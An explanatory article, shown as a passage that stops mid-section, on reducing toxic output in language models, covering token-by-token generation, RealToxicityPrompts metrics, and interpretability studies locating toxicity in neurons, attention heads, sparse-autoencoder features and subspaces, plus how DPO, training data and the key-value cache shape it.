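# Detoxifying Language Models During Token-by-Token Generation

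## What does detoxification mean for a model that writes one token at a time?

Detoxification means making a language model produce less toxic text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a whole word, part of a word or punctuation mark), given the tokens before it. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Web text contains insults, slurs and threats, so the model can produce them too, sometimes after a prompt with nothing offensive in it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) called this behaviour "neural toxic degeneration" and built the test used to evaluate most later detoxification methods.

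The research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic language as a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that someone would probably leave the discussion. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers read this score as the probability that the text is toxic, and usually count the text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. When Gehman and colleagues used the scorer, it was a convolutional neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language separately, but most detoxification papers report the general toxicity score. The scorer has known biases, and it will shut down at the end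 of December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Text detoxification is a separate line of research, despite the similar name. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) describes it as style transfer, in which a system receives a finished toxic sentence and rewrites it in neutral words with the same meaning. Detoxifying a generator, by contrast, means changing what it is likely to write.

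### The chain rule

A generator has no finished sentence to repair. It builds the text from left to right, and the chain rule of probability describes how. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences. An autoregressive model puts it to work by computing every factor with the same network, one after another, and choosing a token each time. When a user supplies a prompt, the prompt joins the condition in every factor. The context at any step is therefore the prompt plus every token generated so far.

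Each token a model picks can change the probabilities for the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the prompt "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once the model has picked "all" and added it to the context, the probability of "the" as the next token rises to 0.77.

This makes toxicity difficult to control. The toxicity score applies to the complete text $x$, but the model computes one factor at a time, before the later tokens exist. A token that is harmless in itself can also make a harmful continuation more likely. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt in which a woman rejects a man's advance and which ends with "he grabbed". The next token "her" makes a violent continuation much more likely than "his" does, though no list of banned words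 would contain either.

Small risks also add up over a continuation. If each of 20 steps had an independent 0.5% chance of producing a toxic token, about 9.5% of continuations would contain at least one, since $1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$. Real steps are not independent, because a toxic token becomes part of the context for every later step.

### One generation step

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a stack of layers. A generation step starts with the newest token in the context. The model looks up its embedding, a vector of learned numbers that stands for that token, and sends it through the layers. At each layer $\ell$ and each position $i$ the network computes one vector, the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update from one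 layer to the next as a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \Delta_i^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_i^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Each layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and both add to the vector instead of replacing it. The contributions of the embedding and lower layers therefore remain available to higher layers.

The feed-forward block processes each position on its own, while attention uses the states at the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). An earlier word can therefore influence the computation at a later position only through attention.

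To do this, the attention block multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search pattern, the key like a label to compare with that pattern, and the value is the content that a position has to contribute. For the newest position $n$, the block compares its query $q_n$ with the key $k_i$ of every position up to $n$ and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values:

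$$o_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Every transformer layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. After attention, the feed-forward block multiplies the vector at position $n$ by two or more further matrices, with a non-linear function between them, before the next layer begins.

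The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, because they depend only on tokens up to their own position. The model therefore stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. When a prompt arrives, the network processes all its tokens in parallel and fills the cache. Each later step computes the hidden states of one new token, appends its keys and values, and attends over everything in the cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". By Singh's formula, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, stores 327,680 bytes per token, or about 164,000 numbers at 16 bits each. An offensive word in the context adds that many numbers to the cache, spread over all 80 layers, and attention can use them at every later step.

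After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the newest position into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits:

$$z_t = W h_t + b$$

In this formula $h_t$ is the final, normalised hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $b$ is a vector of offsets that many models leave out. The logit of a given token is thus the dot product of its row with $h_t$, plus its offset. Among rows of equal length, the one that points most nearly in the direction of $h_t$ receives the highest score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

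$$p(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_t[v])}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_t[u])}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the first logit from 2 to 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The first token is still possible, and the probability it lost is split between the other two in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

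Finally, the model chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Most detoxification studies draw at random instead, usually with nucleus sampling. At a setting of 0.9, this method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from that set. A second setting, the temperature, divides the logits before the softmax, with higher values making the draw more random. The sampled token joins the context, its embedding becomes the input to the next step, and the process repeats until the model draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

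A developer can intervene at four places in this process. Two surveys, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), group existing methods in much the same way. Changing the context alters the input available to attention. The developer can rewrite the prompt or, as in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), shift its embeddings toward less toxic completions. Changing the hidden states while the model runs affects the current prediction and also the keys and values that higher layers write to the cache. Changing the logits raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens at the current step, and affects later steps only through the token the model then draws. Changing the weights, through further training or direct editing, can shift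 every factor in the chain rule for every prompt.

### How researchers measure toxic generation

Because the model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to a polite continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next. A test therefore needs many prompts and many draws for each. Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, scored every sentence with Perspective, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. Without this even sampling, toxic sentences would have been scarce, since only about 2% of the documents in the corpus scored 0.5 or more. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves again. The resulting set has roughly 100,000 prompts, averaging about 12 tokens each, of which 21,744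 count as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

"Non-toxic" describes only the prompt's own score. Half of the full sentences sampled scored as toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts did. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, come from sentences that scored as toxic once the human writer's ending was included. The set therefore measures how a model continues text where toxicity was fairly likely to follow, not how often an ordinary user would encounter an insult.

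For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, and Perspective scores each of them. Two figures summarise the scores. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : \max_{j} s_{ij} > 0.5 \,\}$$

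Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability, which some papers call the toxic rate, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. Both depend on the worst continuation, so they rise as more are sampled. With no prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

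A model can therefore have a toxicity probability of 0.5 even if far fewer than half of its texts are toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the smallest GPT-2 and found that 4.2% crossed the threshold. If every prompt had a 4.2% risk, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic text for about 66% of prompts. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for the same model on non-toxic prompts. The two studies used different samples of prompts, years apart, but one would expect the measured figure to be lower if the risk is concentrated in some prompts and close to zero in others.

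A model could score zero on both measures by writing nonsense, or the same bland sentence every time, so papers also report fluency and diversity. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which comes straight from the chain rule:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers use perplexity in two ways, and the resulting figures are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues ran their detoxified models on ordinary web text to check for damage, and found perplexities between 18.1 and 19.0, against 18.0 for the original GPT-2. Liu and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-2 XL, score the generated continuations to test how natural they look. Repetitive text can also have a low perplexity, so Liu and colleagues also count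 the distinct n-grams (runs of one, two or three tokens) across a prompt's 25 continuations and divide by the length of the text.

Few studies run all 100,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic ones, which requires 250,000 continuations per method, and later papers reuse that sample. A second, harder set contains the 1,225 "challenging" prompts, for which each of the five models in the original study produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others seem harmless but open a quotation or break off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". The result depends heavily on which set is used. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, measured a toxic rate of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B on the non-toxic sample and 0.97 on the challenging one.

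Twenty tokens is about one sentence, so the standard protocol reveals little about how toxicity develops over a long answer. A few later studies use longer continuations. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), for example, uses the same prompts with continuations of 1,000 tokens.

### The 2020 finding and what has changed since

Gehman and colleagues tested five models as their developers had released them. GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, was trained on books, and GPT-2, of similar size, on web pages. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on a broad mix of web text, books and Wikipedia. CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes a control token that selects a style of text, and they ran it once in web style and once in Wikipedia style.

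| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

All five models had a toxicity probability near or above 0.5 even on non-toxic prompts. Size made little difference, since GPT-3 scored about the same as GPT-2 despite being more than a thousand times larger. The Wikipedia setting had produced clearly less toxic text than the others without prompts, but it made little difference once a prompt was present, evidently because the prompt outweighed the style selected by the control token.

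These numbers describe models from 2020. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested newer open models on prompts from DecodingTrust, another benchmark. They report toxicity probabilities of 20 to 22% on non-toxic prompts for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They describe this measure as an average score, but it must be a share of prompts, as in the original definition, because some values reach 98% where the expected maximum is 0.84, and an average can't exceed the expected maximum. Part of the fall since 2020 may come from the scorer rather than the models. Liu and colleagues found 0.52 for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, while Ko and colleagues measured 0.19 for the same model three years later.

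Comparisons within the newer study are safer because one scorer judged all the models. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable answers, lowered the figure on non-toxic prompts to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 and 4.7% for Mistral. On toxic prompts, the base versions of both models exceeded 98%, and the instruction-tuned versions still reached 63% for Llama and 79% for Mistral. Ko and colleagues found 89% for the same instruction-tuned Llama on the challenging set.

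## Where is toxic content represented inside the model?

To remove toxicity from inside a model, a developer first has to find where it is represented. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, each hidden state is a list of 1,024 unlabeled numbers. Researchers usually search these states with a linear probe, a small classifier they train on hidden states while keeping the model fixed.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built such a probe from 561,808 online comments, each with a label of toxic or non-toxic. They ran the comments through GPT-2 Medium and averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each comment. For the average $\bar h$, a probe of this kind computes

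$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \bar h) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the vector $w$ and the constant $c$. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Since $w$ has as many entries as a hidden state, it also defines a direction: the further a state lies along $w$, the more toxic the prediction. To see what the direction stands for, researchers multiply it by the model's output matrix $W$, as if it were a final hidden state, and list the tokens with the highest scores. This technique goes by the name "logit lens". For Lee and colleagues' probe, nearly all the top tokens were obscenities.

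High accuracy shows that hidden states contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text. If the toxic comments in the training set address the reader as "you" more often than the others do, the probe can gain accuracy by detecting direct address, and $w$ will point partly in that direction. Pushing hidden states against $w$ would then make the model avoid "you" even in compliments. The probe also classifies finished comments, whereas a generator has to select each token before the comment is finished.

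Researchers therefore test a direction by changing it and watching the output. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $w$ from the last layer's hidden state while GPT-2 Medium continued 1,199 of the challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.6. An edit this late has a simple effect, however. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the new logits are

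$$W(h - \alpha w) + b = z - \alpha W w$$

so every token's logit changes by a fixed amount, and the obscenities that score highest under $w$ lose the most. The experiment proves that $w$ can suppress swearing, but not how the model came to favour those words in the first place. For that, one has to look at the parts of the network that write to the hidden state.

### Toxic vectors in the feed-forward blocks

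A feed-forward block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state $x$ that it receives:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $f$ is the block's non-linear function, $k_i$ is a key vector and $v_i$ is a value vector. These vectors are weights of the network, unrelated to the attention keys and values in the cache. Each key-value pair makes up a neuron, and $m_i$ is its activation. If the hidden state matches the key, the neuron adds its value vector, which raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 98,304 in all.

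Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by cosine similarity to the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated, −1 opposite) and kept the top 128. Viewed through the logit lens, many of them promoted a recognisable kind of word. One in layer 19 promoted obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promoted "delusional" and "hypocritical", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace" and "coward". Subtracting only the layer-19 vector at the last layer lowered toxicity to 0.305. It also changed the model's first choice after the prompt "Holy" from an obscenity to "Cow".

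Lee and colleagues then asked what happens to these vectors during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. They made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, using ordinary GPT-2 output as the preferred continuation and output steered toward toxicity as the rejected one. DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208.

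The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but their activations had fallen. All the model's parameters, including these vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. Small weight changes in earlier layers added up to a shift $\delta$ in the hidden state $x$, and for the toxic neurons $k_i \cdot (x + \delta)$ was lower than $k_i \cdot x$. Much of the shift came from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative value instead of zero, so each one added a small negative multiple of its weight change to the hidden state.

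DPO had thus bypassed the toxic vectors and left them in place. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. The conference version also covers Llama-2-7B.

### How much single neurons explain

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) also starts from individual neurons. It treats each neuron as a toxicity classifier, using the neuron's highest response anywhere in a sentence as the prediction, and calls the best classifiers "experts". This ranking is limited because it considers each neuron in isolation. Lee and colleagues' last experiment has a related limit. Amplifying seven neurons is enough to restore toxicity, but the model may not need those neurons to produce it.

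Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons account for. In four models, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and set their activations to the averages from the DPO-trained version, leaving the rest of the original model unchanged. They scored the output with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

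| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-lowering neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the effect in every model, and about 3% or less in two of them. An earlier version of the analysis, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated the share at 31.8% by adding up each neuron's contribution along the probe direction.

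The last column shows where the rest came from. A neuron with activation $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i (v_i \cdot w)$ along the toxicity direction $w$. This contribution falls if the activation drops in a neuron whose value vector points toward $w$, or rises in one whose vector points away. DPO lowered the contribution of between 52% and 58% of neurons and raised that of the others, with a small net reduction in each layer. Copying over only the helpful shifts reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and nearly as much in the other two. Yang and colleagues chose these neurons by how training had changed them, and the set includes more than half the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but little evidence about the role of any particular one.

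A second experiment needed no DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons best aligned with the probe, or with its opposite, and changed each one's activation by 1%. Toxicity matched or fell below the DPO figure in all four models, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the neurons with the 500 most toxic value vectors by setting those vectors to zero. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, whereas Lee and colleagues cut it by a third by subtracting one vector. Subtraction can have a larger effect because it counteracts everything along the vector's direction, whichever neurons put it there, when a large multiple of the vector is subtracted at the last layer. Switching off a neuron removes only what that neuron was adding.

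Duan and colleagues conclude that the remaining neurons can together rebuild the toxic direction. They found, for instance, that some "non-toxic" value vectors promote obscenities when their activation is negative. But the small drop doesn't prove this explanation, because toxicity may also reach the output through the attention heads.

### Attention heads and the test of necessity

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, looked for toxicity in attention heads and tried to separate heads that cause toxic output from heads that merely predict it. Their criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Let $Z$ be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if not, and let $Y(Z=z)$ be the outcome if someone set the feature to $z$, with 1 for toxic. Then

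$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z=1)=1 \ \text{and} \ Y(Z=0)=0\big)$$

A value of 0.3 means that 30% of texts would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from ordinary labelled examples. For each head, they fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label of text $i$ from the head's output $z_i$ and a vector $u_i$ of 32 numbers. This second vector comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the heads' outputs, and stands for what the heads have in common on that text, such as its topic and style. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as the fitted weights and $\tau^2$ as the error variance, the head's score is

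$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i \left[ r_i^2 + 2\, r_i\, \gamma \cdot (u_i - \bar u) \right], \qquad r_i = \beta \cdot (z_i - \bar z)$$

A head scores highly if its own contribution to the prediction, $r_i$, varies a lot between texts. The formula uses only correlations, so it measures causation only if $u_i$ captures everything that affects both the head and the label. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it does, and offer a direct test instead.

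In this test, switching off the 6 highest-ranked of LLaMA-3-8B's 1,024 heads, with no other change to the model, reduced toxicity by 6.9%. Switching off 12 reduced it by 10.0%, 24 by 12.8% and 36 by 16.4%, and perplexity stayed near its starting level throughout. When the heads were ranked by probe accuracy instead, switching off the top 12 raised toxicity by 3.1%, and switching off 36 nearly doubled perplexity, to 30.5. The heads from which a probe reads toxicity most accurately were therefore not the ones that produced it. More than four-fifths of the toxicity remained even with the top 36 heads from the first ranking off, so those heads weren't its only source.

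To detoxify a model, Wang and colleagues shift the outputs of the chosen heads toward their average on non-toxic text. They compared their ranking of heads with the probe-accuracy ranking on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Their ranking gave lower toxicity in all twelve combinations, by 0.01 to 0.05 on Detoxify's scale. On statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity score was 0.250 unedited, 0.208 with probe-ranked heads and 0.183 with theirs. Human ratings of 60 outputs per method gave the same order, but the two rankings differed by about one output, and both raters had co-written the paper. The edit also lowered LLaMA's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

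### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons and heads are units of the architecture, and a concept such as toxicity need not line up with either. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns units of its own. It rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f a_f d_f$$

Each $d_f$ is a learned direction, and its coefficient $a_f$, zero for most tokens, shows how strongly the "feature" is present.

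Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small (about 25,000 features per layer) and Gemma-2-2B (about 16,000). To find the toxic features, they fed in a string of profane and derogatory words and listed the five features that responded most strongly and, separately, the ten that responded to the most tokens. They then read the features' automatic descriptions on the website Neuronpedia and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight features per layer. The second list gave better results. Because the search began with offensive words, it was likely to miss features for contempt in polite language.

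Setting a toxic feature to zero lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. As with single neurons, subtracting the feature's direction lowered toxicity much more than zeroing the feature. Goyal and colleagues subtracted $d_f$ at every token, scaled by the feature's highest recorded activation and a strength setting between 0.5 and 2.5. GPT-2's toxicity came close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but a language model used to grade fluency rated nearly all of the text incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, while its fluency stayed roughly level.

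Applying the subtraction only where a toxic feature was active preserved more of GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. Even at full strength, the subtraction barely changed either model's scores on general ability benchmarks. The largest drop was about 6%, on a set of yes-or-no questions. These benchmarks mostly have the model choose between given answers, so they can miss a collapse in the quality of its writing.

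Goyal and colleagues also tried a larger dictionary for Gemma, with about 65,000 features. Steering with its best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller dictionary, because the larger one had split toxicity into narrower features. Subtracting the sum of the toxic features instead reduced the gap to 0.01.

### A few neurons, a subspace per layer, or a shared one

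Researchers disagree about which of these units best describes where toxicity is located. The best recent evidence that it is stored in a specific part of the model comes from *On localizing and deleting toxic memories in large language models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined toxic replies that GPT-2 XL gave to innocuous-looking prompts and traced them to the model's early feed-forward layers. Editing those layers cut toxic generation from 62.9% to 28.6% but raised perplexity from 78 to 106. Random edits to early layers also reduced toxicity, but they damaged the text more. Targeting the edits therefore mainly limited the side effects, and the experiment doesn't show that toxicity is stored only in the layers identified.

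A different account holds that toxicity occupies a toxic subspace, a small set of directions, and that each layer has its own. This is the basis of ProFS, a weight-editing method by Uppaal and colleagues (2024). It compares hidden-state vectors for matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, and models them as

$$x^+ = a^+\mu + Bf + \tilde B \tilde f + u^+, \qquad x^- = a^-\mu + \tilde B \tilde f + u^-$$

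where $\mu$ stands for common words, $\tilde B \tilde f$ for the shared content, $u$ for noise and $Bf$ for the toxic part. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared content. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then extracts the toxic directions from the differences.

Duan and colleagues argue that this procedure works only in some layers. They applied it to 500 sentence pairs and read each layer's top direction through the logit lens. In Qwen3-0.6B, layers 7, 21 and 22 gave obscenities, layer 0 gave unrelated fragments, and layers 12 and 27 gave official-sounding words such as "ratified" and "Conference". They attribute the results in the other three layers to noise swamping a weak toxic component. That may be right for layer 0, but layers 12 and 27 may still encode toxicity. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign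 of a direction arbitrary, so a direction with official-sounding words at one end could have obscenities at the other.

In place of separate subspaces, Duan and colleagues propose a global one that all layers share. Part of their evidence is strong. In an earlier version, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, found that the five most toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium came from layers 14 to 21 and were almost identical to one another. Their other argument is weaker. They took a toxic direction $d$ from a middle layer, added 100 times $d$ to average hidden states from the first and last layers, and found that the logit lens now gave obscenities there too. But the logit lens is linear:

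$$W(x + 100d) = Wx + 100\,Wd$$

If $Wd$ favours obscenities, a large enough multiple will produce them from any $x$, whether or not that layer ever uses the direction.

Removing directions from the weights is a better test. GLOSS, which Duan and colleagues built on the shared subspace, left less toxicity than ProFS in Qwen3-8B (0.253 versus 0.317) and almost the same amount in Gemma-2-9B (0.228 versus 0.231). Removing random directions barely reduced toxicity. Some directions therefore clearly contribute more to toxicity than others, and neighbouring middle and later layers share some of them. It is not yet known whether the first and last layers do too.

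Firmer evidence suggests that one direction is too few to represent toxicity. When Lee and colleagues decomposed their 128 toxic vectors, the first component promoted general insults and obscenities, and the second promoted sexual terms. Yang and colleagues tried replacing their single probe with three such components and found that the same neuron could increase toxicity along one and reduce it along another. Their division of neurons into toxic and anti-toxic therefore depends partly on the choice of a single direction.

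### How training data shapes the representation

All these studies take a finished model and search it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether the training data determines how easy toxicity is to isolate. A model has to represent more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so directions overlap, and an edit to one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure this overlap with an entanglement score. For concepts with unit-length directions $v_1, \dots, v_N$,

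$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A score of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all others, and a score of 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept's direction. In a toy transformer with four-dimensional hidden states and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data had the most entangled directions. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the level of the other patterns.

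Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data, which makes toxicity rare in what the model sees. To test the effect of adding it back, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the forum 4chan. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs for each mixture. They didn't measure entanglement in these models, but used probe accuracy as an indirect sign of it. Probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the model without 4chan data, and more heads reached high accuracy.

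They then steered 30 heads in each model away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table gives Perspective scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
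| No 4chan | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model, but it was less toxic at all three steering strengths on both sets of prompts.

 

The same nominal strength also raised the 4chan model's loss more, so a fair comparison needs the two models at similar loss. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and the other model scored 19.8, but they were about level on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 and 13.3. Most of the 4chan model's advantage is on ToxiGen, which Li and colleagues also used to train their probes.

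The benefit of 4chan data was clearer with DPO on RealToxicityPrompts, where the model trained without it scored 29.7 and the 10% model scored 13.0, at nearly the same loss. Raising the share above 10% did not reduce toxicity further. With steering, toxicity rose beyond that share, though it stayed below the level of the model without 4chan data. With DPO, the RealToxicityPrompts score rose to 16.0 at a share of 20%. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and recommend finding it by experiment.

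## How does the text already written carry toxicity forward?

How active a model's toxic neurons and attention heads become depends on the hidden states they receive, which depend on the context. Earlier text affects the next token through two channels. The first is the words themselves, because a model trained on human writing tends to continue a text in the same manner, so insults make further insults more likely. The second is the key-value cache, which attention uses at every later step.

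In an ordinary run the two channels always match, because the same tokens produce the same cache. They stop matching when a developer intervenes. If a filter replaces a slur with a harmless word, the current step is clean, but the cache still holds the entries of the hostile sentence that led up to it, and the next step uses those entries again.

### What the cache holds

In the first layer, a token's key and value come from its own embedding. From the second layer on, they come from a hidden state that also contains information attention has brought in from earlier tokens. The word "and" therefore has different cached keys and values after an insult than after a compliment. If a developer deletes the insult but keeps the cached keys and values for the words after it, part of the insult's influence may remain.

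*KV-Repurpose* (2026), which studies the reuse of cached text segments, gives direct evidence that deleted text can leave traces in the cache entries of the text that followed it. In one experiment, a family name preceded a passage, and the system kept only the passage's cache entries. When the model later answered questions from those entries, it occasionally reproduced the name, although the passage didn't contain it. The experiment was brief and concerned names rather than toxicity, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the deleted text's content.

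Editing the cache can also change a model's behaviour without changing the existing text. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tried to encourage step-by-step reasoning by adding one vector to the cached keys and another to the cached values. They did this once, before generation began, at a single position near the end of the prompt in every layer. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, and its score on school mathematics fell slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. These figures don't measure toxicity, but they show that altering one position can influence a whole answer.

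### How much the prompt matters

The toxicity of an unmodified model varies greatly with the prompt. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025, the conference version of their 2024 paper) reports that Llama-2-7B has a toxic rate of 0.190 on non-toxic prompts and 0.974 on challenging ones. Its expected maximum toxicity rises from 0.323 to 0.870.
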